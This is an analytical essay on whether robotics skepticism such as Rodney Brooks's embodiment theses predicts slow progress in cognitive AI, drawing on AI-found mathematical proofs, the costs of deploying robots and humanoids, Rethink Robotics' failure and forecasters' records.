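| Fetch the mop | 0.6 | 0.1, because it is behind a closed door | 0.06 |
| Fetch the sponge | 0.3 | 0.9, because it is on the counter | 0.27 |

The robot fetches the sponge. The language model contributes common sense, and the robot contributes knowledge of the room.

Companies are building such robots in the opposite order to the one Brooks planned. He expected to add reasoning last, on top of layers that reliably moved the robot around and handled objects. The companies already have the reasoning and are still working on the lower layers.

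Brooks thinks robots are being trained in the wrong way. In his January 2026 review, he wrote that current training methods either ignore a robot's forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, and he called this the most important sentence of the review. He said these methods reduce robots to "just apps with legs and arms", which are situated but not embodied.

Physical Intelligence's Robot Olympics results support the skill thesis. The comparison model that started without robot training never completed a task, so general knowledge from the internet was evidently not enough to control a gripper.

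Other results show that practice with a simulated body or a different robot can be enough for at least some skills, so the skill thesis is too strict if it requires a robot to practise with its own body. Walking robots learn mostly in simulation, and π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of arms that had never practised on laundry.

### Two proofs from 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the construction thesis because it requires a great deal of reasoning and no physical action. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard method provides. No efficient algorithm can do this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe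 is false.

The proof came with a version that a program called Lean can check step by step. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the proof felt like the work of someone "on psychedelics" who name-dropped a lot of earlier research. The day after the release, no human seemed to have understood more than a few of the 372 results. Three computer scientists had already rushed out a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

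On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below any given value can differ from a standard estimate. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether AI would need several more years to prove it, and that he had advised against being sure of such things. In the title, he makes fun of a 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a harsher version of Brooks's complaint that they only sound right.

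The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported. If a model wrote that many lines and made one random error per million, the chance of having no errors would be

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^17,400,000 ≈ e^(−17.4) ≈ 1 in 36 million

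A model that produced only plausible-looking lines would therefore fail. Proofs this long are possible because Lean reports each error and the model can correct it. This supports Brooks's view that language models need surrounding mechanisms. But a proof checker can only reject bad steps, so the good ideas have to come from somewhere else.

In this case, some of them came from a person, Alpöge, who steered the work from an easier setting to one in which he thought two ideas could be combined. He says Claude supplied a key idea near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Unique Games proof is therefore clearer evidence of what AI can do by itself.

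These proofs refute the construction thesis as Brooks stated it in 1990. Systems without bodies, which work with typed input and output, have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Brooks also complained at the time that traditional AI showed off sophisticated reasoning in "impoverished domains", but this complaint does not fit language models well. Mathematics is arguably a narrow domain, since a formal proof has exact rules, much like chess, but language models also write software and discuss everyday life, unlike the chess programs of that era.

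A defender could also set a different standard for intelligence. Brooks still wants an agent that knows what has changed since yesterday and what will probably stay the same tomorrow, which he considers essential for looking after vulnerable people. That is a reasonable requirement for a care robot, but a system that can prove the Unique Games Conjecture is intelligent in some important sense even if it lacks this knowledge.

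The proofs have no bearing on the origins thesis, which is about how intelligence evolved, or on the skill thesis, because they involved no physical manipulation.

### Do language models inherit human experience?

The best reply in defence of embodiment is that language models depended on bodies indirectly. They learned from text written by people, who had learned what "heavy", "behind" and "enough" mean by moving around and handling things. On this view, the models gained the results of human experience without having to repeat it. All the earlier research cited in the Unique Games proof is consistent with this view, because people wrote it.

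The reply is probably right about where much of the models' knowledge comes from. But it replaces the construction thesis with a much weaker claim, that the builders of an intelligent system need records left by creatures with bodies. AI companies already have those records, so the weaker claim gives no reason to expect that developing purely cognitive AI will require better robots.

It is also unclear how much the inheritance explains. Moshkovitz said that the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new construction, so the AI did more than repeat what it had read. Someone defending the inheritance argument can answer that new mathematics always builds on inherited concepts, but this is equally true of human mathematicians. A real test would be to train a system without human text, perhaps using only a proof checker, and see whether it developed interesting mathematics. Programs that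 learn chess only by playing against themselves have passed a small version of this test, but chess has complete rules and a clear winner.

The idea of inheritance is more useful for explaining what language models lack. Mathematicians write down most of what a reader needs to follow a proof, but hardly anyone describes how their fingers tighten when a wet cup starts to slip. This fits the data explanation of Moravec's paradox. If companies can use gloves and teleoperated robots to record enough skilled handling, machines may inherit that part of human experience too.

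## What it costs to put robots to work

A robot that has learned a skill still has to earn back what its owner spends on it, and most of that money usually goes on things other than the robot itself. Cost would therefore be a reason to expect slow deployment even if researchers solved the problems of learning and touch.

### What a buyer pays for

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to load metal parts into a milling machine. The arm comes without a gripper, so the factory needs one that fits the parts. It also needs a feeder that presents each part in the same position, fences or sensors to protect the staff, and a link between the arm's controller and the milling machine. Engineers then program the movements and test the installation, called a cell, against agreed targets. According to HowToRobot's *Robot price*, a complex job that needs custom development can vastly increase these costs,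 and the buyer must also pay for training.

The table gives part of the breakdown in LanPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a guide from an engineering firm. Installation and commissioning come on top.

| Item | Share of the cell's cost | Typical spending |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm and controller | 25–35% | $35,000–$90,000 |
| Gripper and other tooling | 10–20% | $8,000–$45,000 |
| Fixtures and feeders | 10–20% | $10,000–$50,000 |
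| Safety equipment | 8–15% | $7,000–$35,000 |
| Controls and links to other machines | 10–15% | $12,000–$40,000 |

On these figures, a working cell costs about three to four times as much as the robot. Zane Michael of the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, quoted in Inbolt's *What are Integration Costs?*, gives a higher rule of thumb of four to six times the robot's price for a complete installation. He says that a small robot for under $20,000 comes "in a box", with no gripper, engineering or safety equipment. Both estimates come from companies in the business, and the ratio depends heavily on the job.

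After a robot starts work, its owner still has to pay for maintenance, electricity and people to clear stoppages. A jointed hand that lasts only a month or two would add a lot to these costs.

### When a robot pays for itself

Buyers often judge a robot by its payback time:

payback time = total cost / (yearly labour savings − yearly running costs)

A hypothetical cell has a $50,000 robot and $150,000 of integration, which covers everything else the robot needs before it can work. The robot replaces one worker on each of two shifts, or 4,000 hours of work a year, and each worker costs $30 an hour. One supervisor, who also costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots, which adds $6 an hour to the cost of each. Maintenance and electricity cost $16,000 a year.

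Yearly saving: 4,000 × ($30 − $6) − $16,000 = $80,000

Payback time: $200,000 / $80,000 = 2.5 years

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Payback time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years |
| The robot is free | 1.9 years |
| Integration costs half as much | 1.6 years |
| Integration costs twice as much | 4.4 years |
| The robot works one shift | 6.3 years |
| The robot works three shifts | 1.6 years |
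| One supervisor for ten robots | 2.2 years |
| One supervisor for two robots | 4.5 years |
| One supervisor for each robot | Never |
| The robot works half as fast as a person | 10 years |

The price of the robot matters least. Supervision matters a great deal when each supervisor handles few robots, because a robot that needs its own supervisor saves no labour, but going from five robots per supervisor to ten makes little difference. Hours of use and speed always matter a great deal. A robot that works at half speed needs as much supervision and maintenance as one at full speed but replaces half as much labour.

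Stoppages can be even more expensive. If the robot feeds a production line that loses $1,000 per idle hour, 80 hours of stoppages a year cancel the whole saving. That is only 2% of the robot's working time, which helps explain why factories demand such low failure rates.

The calculation also assumes that the factory keeps making the same part for at least two and a half years. A company that changes its products every year would have to pay for much of the integration again before the robot had paid for itself.

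### Where robots work now

Despite these costs, factories installed a record number of industrial robots in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main statistical body, counted more than 600,000 new ones, 11% more than in 2024. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the total in use reached 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. China installed 354,000 of the new robots and the United States about 38,500. IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 8% a year.

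Robots are still scarce compared with workers. In 2024 Western Europe had 267 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, North America 204 and Asia 131, according to IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). IFR's national figures vary much more. South Korea had 1,220, about one for every eight workers, while Germany had 449, the United States 307 and China 166.

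Most companies have no robots. In 2018 about 2% of American firms used them, according to a Census Bureau survey, and about 7% of European Union firms with at least ten employees did, according to Eurostat. These surveys are old, and they include many businesses with little use for an industrial arm. But the payback example suggests why small manufacturers in particular hold back, since they often run one shift and make small batches.

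### How many humanoids do paid work

Humanoid sales are growing much faster, but nobody knows exactly how many robots have been shipped. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated about 13,000 shipments (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). Another research firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, worth roughly $440 million, or about $24,000 per robot (CGTN, 2026). Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts the number of robots made, rather than shipped, at more than 20,000.

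Counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. TechNode reported that about 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide (*Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026), while IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). IFR is only now starting to collect its own figures on humanoids.

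What the robots do matters more than how many there are. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks down just over 22,000 robots by use. The robot numbers in the table are calculated from the report's percentages.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and collecting training data | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
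| Service and guidance, for instance in shops | About 19% | About 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | About 2,900 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | About 1,100 |

Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, compared with the some 300,000 ordinary industrial robots they would normally install in that time. TechNode, by contrast, reports that more than 70% of humanoids go to "industrial and commercial" uses. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes entertainment, because companies in China rent out humanoids for performances. Such rentals are not evidence that the robots can replace workers.

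Interact Analysis estimated that about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, or some 2,000, went into real-world use. Most of these deployments were small trials that depended on government subsidies, strategic investors or partnerships with suppliers. In one trial, described in Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI*, a wheeled humanoid moved totes from a stack to a conveyor at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Companies must have bought far fewer than 2,000 humanoids purely because they saved money.

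Some humanoids that do real work need a lot of human attention. The *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*, a list of sites from the market-research blog New Market Pitch, includes one where a contractor for Agility Robotics supervises the robot during its shifts. If each robot needs its own supervisor on a local wage, someone is losing money on the robot.

Teleoperation could change that calculation without any advance in autonomy. Suppose the robot in the payback example has a full-time operator in another country who costs $10 an hour and uses it to work as fast as a local worker could. The robot then saves 4,000 × ($30 − $10) − $16,000 = $64,000 a year and pays for itself in about three years. Interact Analysis expects the first real commercial deployments to be teleoperated, in dangerous jobs and where wages differ greatly between regions. Such deployments would not be evidence of autonomy.

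Interact Analysis expects large-scale commercial use of humanoids only after 2032, and forecasts that shipments for real-world work will pass 700,000 in 2035. IDC is more optimistic about total sales and expects more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030 (*From Task Execution to Value Creation*, 2026). Musk's figure of a billion humanoids within ten years would require an average of 100 million a year, over a hundred times either firm's forecast.

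### Rethink Robotics and the robot that was easy to teach

Brooks tried to remove part of the integration cost himself. In 2008 he co-founded Rethink Robotics, which made robots that factory workers could teach without a programmer and work beside without a fence. The company launched the two-armed Baxter in 2012 and the one-armed Sawyer in 2015. It raised $149.5 million and closed on 3 October 2018 (Crowe, 2018, *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*).

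The main problem was in the joints. In most robot arms, a motor turns the joint through stiff gears. Rethink put a spring between the gears and the joint. If the arm hit someone, the spring absorbed some of the shock and gave the robot more time to brake. The robot could also calculate force from how far the spring had deformed. The design allowed cheaper motors and gearboxes as well.

But a springy arm is hard to position accurately. If a joint flexes by one degree, a gripper one metre away moves by about 17 millimetres. Rethink tried to correct such errors with software, which was expensive, and could not replace the springs without redesigning the robot.

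Some buyers of Rethink Robotics' Baxter and Sawyer robots had to do extra work to use them. Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters to load and unload machines. The robots missed their marks, and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting, according to ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*. Cox Container in Alabama was happy with its Sawyer but had to get a local machine shop to build a gripper for it. Electronic Design's *Farewell to Sawyer and Rethink Robotics* describes another user that prepared materials specially so that its Sawyer could assemble them, in effect creating a job for the robot.

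Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on Rethink's board, told ASME that manufacturers rarely rearranged their production lines and cared little about how quickly they could retrain a robot. Brooks had seen this risk by 2012, when he told an audience of engineers that he didn't know whether customers would consider ease of teaching important. He also said that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work.

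Rethink's Danish rival, Universal Robots, sold conventional stiff arms that could also work near people. They started at nearly $50,000, while Rethink's Sawyer cost about $26,000 with accessories. Yet Universal had sold more than 8,000 robots by the end of 2015, while Rethink had sold little more than 1,000, many of them to universities. One distributor sold no Rethink robots in its first year with the company. After switching to Universal, it sold one robot in the first week and 18 in the first year.

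Rethink's failure is good evidence that easy programming and a low price cannot make up for poor precision. It is weaker evidence that easy programming doesn't matter, because Universal's robots were easy to program too. Universal also let other companies make grippers, cameras and sensors for its arms, which lowered integration costs other than programming. Rethink might have survived if a Chinese buyer had not withdrawn over fears that the US government would block the sale.

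Baxter did succeed in university laboratories, where researchers wanted a safe robot that they could reprogram every week. Many of the first buyers of today's humanoids are also university laboratories. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, was getting 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Baxter's strong sales to researchers did not lead to strong sales to factories, so humanoid sales to researchers are a poor guide to what factories will buy now.

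### Brooks's four time scales

The table gives an example for each of the four time scales in Brooks's August 2026 essay.

| Stage | How long it takes, according to Brooks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Ten to twenty years, sometimes much longer | Researchers published a model of neurons in 1943, but neural networks took over image labelling only in 2012 |
| Hype | Often very little time | San Francisco's buses had no advertisements for AI agents in mid-2025 and were full of them a year later |
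| Deployment at scale | Twenty years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Changing the economy | More than fifty years of deployment | Domestic electrification and shipping containers |

Brooks adds that a technology often has a "gold rush phase" once it works in the laboratory, with major improvements every six months or so. Robot learning seems to be in that phase now. People who see only that phase may expect deployment to move at the same speed, but some customers wait to see how it works for others, some don't want to change how they work, and suppliers have to build factories and hire support staff.

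These reasons are more useful than the number of years because we can check whether each still applies. Manufacturing seems to be much less of an obstacle than it was. Universal Robots took about ten years to sell its first 25,000 arms, whereas the two largest humanoid makers, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped more than 16,000 robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. Customers still need robots that pay for themselves, but most of those humanoids went to buyers who did not have that requirement.

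Chatbots are a clear exception to the twenty years that Brooks allows for software. They reached hundreds of millions of people within about three years, but people could use them on phones and computers they already owned. A robot lacks this advantage unless it can do without most of the integration work, such as choosing a gripper and building a fence.

An example from Brooks's own research also shows why past delays may not repeat. In 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed a way for a robot to correct its map. Errors in a robot's estimated position build up as it moves. When it recognises a place it has visited before, it can work out how far it has drifted and correct the positions in between. Brooks writes in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that this technique took thirty years to start becoming practical, and that the camera-based version became practical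 at scale only with cheap graphics chips. Demand for deep learning had made those chips cheap. So part of the delay came from waiting for another industry to supply a component. Roboticists who need the same chips today can already buy them, although they may have to wait for other components, such as durable hands.

Future rates therefore need not match past ones, but a forecaster who expects faster deployment should be able to say which cause of delay has gone away.

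### One general robot or many specialised ones

Optimists argue that putting robots to work will become cheaper because mass production will make robots cheap, AI agents will program them, and a general-purpose robot will spread its cost over many tasks.

eWeek reported that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, while the company's profit margin rose to nearly 60%. If that margin applies to its humanoids, each costs only about $10,000 to make, so the price could fall much further. But the robot is usually a third of the cost of a factory cell or less, and in the payback example, payback took almost two years even with a free robot.

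AI agents are already capable programmers, but free programming would have a similarly limited effect, because controls make up only 10–15% of the cost in LanPDT's breakdown. If an AI agent did all of that work for nothing, and controls were 15% of the cost in the example, the payback time would fall from 2.5 years to about 2.1. An agent might also shorten testing, but it could not machine a gripper or put up a fence. Even so, IFR thinks that easier programming and integration are already opening automation to new customers.

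The argument from generality is much better, because generality could remove most of the remaining cost. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) describes humanoids that can do diverse tasks without an expensive redesign of the product or the building. Suppose a small factory has ten jobs that each take 400 hours a year. Under the earlier assumptions, a separate $200,000 cell for any one of them would never pay for itself, because upkeep would cost more than the labour it saved. If a $100,000 general robot does all ten, and each costs $10,000 to set up, the total is $200,000 for 4,000 hours of work a year, and the robot pays for itself in 2.5 years. If each job costs $100,000 to set up, it takes almost 14 years.

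The figure to track is therefore the cost of adding one more task. Physical Intelligence's customer Almond had a robot smoothing parts after four days of work with a general model, which suggests that this cost can be low for some jobs. The Rethink story is only limited evidence against this argument. Maeder's customers did not value flexibility, but companies that already buy robots tend to have stable production lines. The main market for a flexible robot would be companies that have never bought a robot.

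Where a single job can keep a machine busy all day, generality adds no value, and a faster or more precise specialised machine wins, as Universal's did. The human shape also has drawbacks. If a walking robot needs a fence, the buyer still has to change the building. Food Logistics' *Humanoid Robots to Experience Uptick in Demand in China, U.S. Markets* quotes an Interact Analysis researcher who sees wheeled platforms emerging as the preferred design for industry in the near term and notes that humanoids still lack safety standards, certification and insurance.

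A general policy also doesn't require a general-purpose body such as a humanoid. Physical Intelligence trains one model to control many kinds of robot, so a cheap arm on a fixed stand can benefit from the same training as a humanoid. If learned policies make it cheaper to add a task, they will make specialised and semi-specialised machines more attractive too. Progress in robot learning is therefore a better reason to expect more robots in general than more humanoids in particular.

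The case for a general robot is strongest in the home, where no single chore fills a day. If a $20,000 robot saved its owner an hour of housework every day, and the owner valued that hour at $20, it would pay for itself in less than three years, before repairs. The main obstacles at home are therefore what robots can do and how safely they can do it. Households already own specialised machines for the chores that are easiest to automate, such as washing clothes and dishes. The remaining chores include folding the clothes and putting the dishes away, which need dexterity that robots still lack.

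## Whether robotics expertise bears on forecasts of purely cognitive AI

Programming, accounting and most scientific analysis don't require the dexterity needed to put the dishes away. Some roboticists still expect AI to take far longer to master this cognitive work than AI companies promise. Brooks regards the mass replacement of office workers as hype, and lists expert systems as an earlier example of such hype. Promoters of expert systems said the programs would capture specialists' knowledge and let companies lay off workers.

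The argument from robots to cognitive AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical AI took much longer than its promoters promised.
2. The causes of the delay were general and had little to do with robots in particular.
3. The same causes affect programming, science and office work.
4. Cognitive AI will therefore also take much longer than its promoters promise.

The first premise is true of products, since many driverless cars were at least five years late and some never arrived. Whether the other two are true depends on what caused the delays. The conclusion is ambiguous, because "take longer" can mean that AI will not yet be able to do the work or that employers will be slow to use it.

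### Five causes of delay

The table gives a rough judgement of how far five causes of delay in robotics apply to cognitive work.

| Cause | Programming | Science | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Hardly | Hardly in mathematics, strongly in experiments | Partly |
| Rare failures | Partly | Partly | Strongly where mistakes are permanent |
| Hardware | Hardly | Strongly in laboratories | Hardly |
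| Integration | Partly | Partly | Strongly |
| Human oversight | Partly | Strongly where nobody can check results quickly | Strongly |

Programmers have published a huge amount of code, and a computer can run a new program to see whether it works, so a model can practise on problems that nobody has solved for it. An experimental chemist gets data only as fast as they can run experiments. Office work is in between, because text is plentiful but a company rarely writes down why it gave one customer a discount and refused another. Newman points out that when AI fails at knowledge work, it is often because nobody gave it enough context. An employer can fix some of this by giving the model access to its files, which is much cheaper than recording thousands of hours of people skilfully handling objects.

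Rare failures carry over more directly, because errors compound in any long task. The evaluation group METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. In May 2026 the best horizon at 80% success was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its horizon at 99% success is

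3.1 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.8 ≈ 0.14 hours ≈ 8 minutes

At 99.9% reliability, the horizon is about 50 seconds. These figures are illustrative, because real models don't fail at a constant rate and newer models have longer horizons. But they show that a model that usually completes tasks that take half a morning can still be far from dependable.

Failures in programming usually do less harm than failures in a kitchen. A test can reveal the error, the model can try again with a little more computing, and the programmer can restore the old version. A payment to the wrong account or a missed diagnosis can't be fixed this way. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One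 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. Roboticists would recognise this kind of failure, in which a system works in a demonstration but not in deployment.

Roboticists' arguments about hardware apply least to purely cognitive AI. It needs chips and electricity, but it doesn't depend on mechanical fingers that wear out, and a company can send an improved model to all its customers on the same day, whereas an improved robot hand has to be manufactured first.

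Integration is a serious obstacle in offices, where a model needs access to records, permission to act and staff who will change how they work. But OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, more than 200 times the value of all the humanoids that IDC counted in 2025. This revenue shows that many customers can use these models without the engineering that a robot cell requires, though it doesn't show that AI has replaced any workers.

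The cost of human oversight depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a person needs *T* hours to do a task and *r* hours to check the AI's version, and redoes the task whenever the AI has failed. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the person spends on average

*r* + (1 − *p*)*T* hours

If an AI succeeds at an eight-hour programming task 80% of the time, a person still has to check every result and redo the failures. When checking takes one hour, this averages 2.6 hours per task, a large saving. When checking takes seven hours, it averages 8.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. A robot that needs its own supervisor likewise saves no human time.

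Open-ended work is slow to check because no test settles whether an answer is good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with easily verified answers. They asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Stronger models may already do better, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

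The third premise is therefore mostly false for programming and mathematics. It is more plausible for experimental science and for office work where mistakes have serious consequences, but even there it is a better argument that adoption will be slow than that AI will be unable to do the work.

### When to trust an expert's judgement

Roboticists might recognise overpromising by instinct, in a way that a list of causes does not capture. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for showing how experts go wrong, and Klein for studying firefighters and others whose snap judgements were good. They agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but stock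 pickers and people who make long-term political forecasts do not.

A roboticist's judgment about whether a gripper will drop a wet mug meets both conditions well, because friction behaves the same way every day and the mug either falls or doesn't. Thousands of such trials should also make roboticists good at spotting what a video leaves out.

Predicting the year when home robots will go on sale is a different task. Feedback on such forecasts takes decades, so a roboticist can learn from only a few in a career, and the methods change in the meantime. Holson understood robot hands well enough to design good tests for them, but he badly misjudged how soon robots would pass. Brooks has similarly been better at identifying which technologies would not arrive soon than at predicting when others would arrive.

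Most roboticists have no special practice in judging language models. They can try the models and notice errors, as Brooks did with his compiler, but so can any programmer. Their experience might mislead them, because a failure in robotics often points to a problem that will last for years, whereas a newer language model may fix the same kind of failure within months. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals who are skilled at some tasks often don't know where their skill ends. A roboticist who works daily with vision-language-action models is better placed to judge, but mainly on questions about robots.

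In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple extrapolation of recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own specialty.

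These forecasts were about politics and economics, so they are only indirect evidence about technology. But they are a reason to be wary of any roboticist who thinks everything takes decades or that intelligence requires a body, and equally of anyone who thinks more computing power solves every problem. The finding about simple extrapolation is also relevant, because over the last 18 months extrapolation would have predicted progress in cognitive AI better than most experts did.

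### How forecasters did on cognitive AI

The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over those 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

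| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
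| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most but still far too cautious. He explains that AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and that he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which then continued.

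The researchers' largest error was in mathematics, where their median forecast was 28 years too late. Experts surveyed in 2025 were closer. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

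Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of them measure the same progress. Most also concern work with answers that a computer can check, and the causes of delay in robotics apply least to such work. His scorecard is therefore strong evidence against applying the transfer argument to mathematics and programming, but weaker evidence about open-ended office work. The last row of the table supports the skeptics, because AI has so far become much more capable without visibly changing GDP or employment.

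Superforecasters' poor results also weaken the defence that roboticists reason as good forecasters do. Good forecasters often start from Brooks's assumption that this time is no different. The assumption usually works, but it led superforecasters to underestimate how fast cognitive AI would progress.

### What surveys say about the longer term

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor.

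The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Including it gives roughly

Chance by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%

Chance by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%

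Chance by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s. This combination of medians is approximate, but it shows that reporting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more optimistic than they were.

Long timelines for cognitive AI are therefore common among people who have never built a robot. But the same panel was already too cautious in a near-term forecast. Its experts expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and it reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The definition of AGI is also strict, since one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. A forecaster could therefore give a late date for AGI and still expect AI to do most office work much sooner.

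None of the large surveys appears to report roboticists' forecasts separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy, but roboticists were not one of the groups it compared. These surveys therefore don't show whether roboticists as a group expect slower progress in cognitive AI, or whether a few prominent skeptics give that impression.

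Surveys also differ in whether they separate physical from cognitive work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey conducted in 2023, asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when they could take over every occupation. Both questions covered physical work. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though the two questions sound almost the same. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by limiting its AGI question to non-physical work, and has asked about robotics in a separate round.

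A few forecasts deal only with physical work. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* cites an expert panel from 2020 and 2021, which predicted that within ten years machines would take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes. It also cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for bullish forecasts about AI and robots, who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for household chores is about a decade away. Hurst, a cautious roboticist, also estimated ten years for useful home robots, and the outliers are executives such as Musk.

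### How cognitive AI could speed up robotics

Even if roboticists are right about today's robots, cognitive AI could speed up robotics research enough to make their timelines too long. AI agents can write control software, build simulators and suggest designs for motors and hands. They could also grade some of the robot recordings that people now grade for companies such as Physical Intelligence.

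How much this helps depends on the share of the work that happens in a computer. If that share is *f* and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a new robot hand takes nine months, three for design and programming and six for making and testing it. If AI does the design and programming ten times faster, the whole project takes 6.3 months, about 1.4 times as fast as before. Even instant design and programming would save only a third of the time. However clever the designer, a test rig that closes the hand once a second needs 58 days to reach five million cycles.

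Improving designs could save more time than producing them faster, because engineers might need, for example, three rounds of building and testing instead of ten. Accurate simulation would help reduce the number of rounds, but simulators are least reliable for contact and wear, which matter most for robot hands.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, disagree with people who expect superintelligent language models to "solve" robotics. They argue that robotics has no single solution because different physical jobs need different abilities, which AI will acquire gradually as people deploy and train it in the real world. They point to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model, which worked in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, but only after training on recordings of many other robots and on subtasks that people had labelled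 by hand.

Their reply is convincing about current models but less so about much more capable ones, which might need far fewer recordings. It also serves their interests, since a physical AI laboratory would have less to do if language models solved the problem. Roboticists can still say which experiments a superintelligent designer would have to run and how long each would take, which is useful however capable the designer is.

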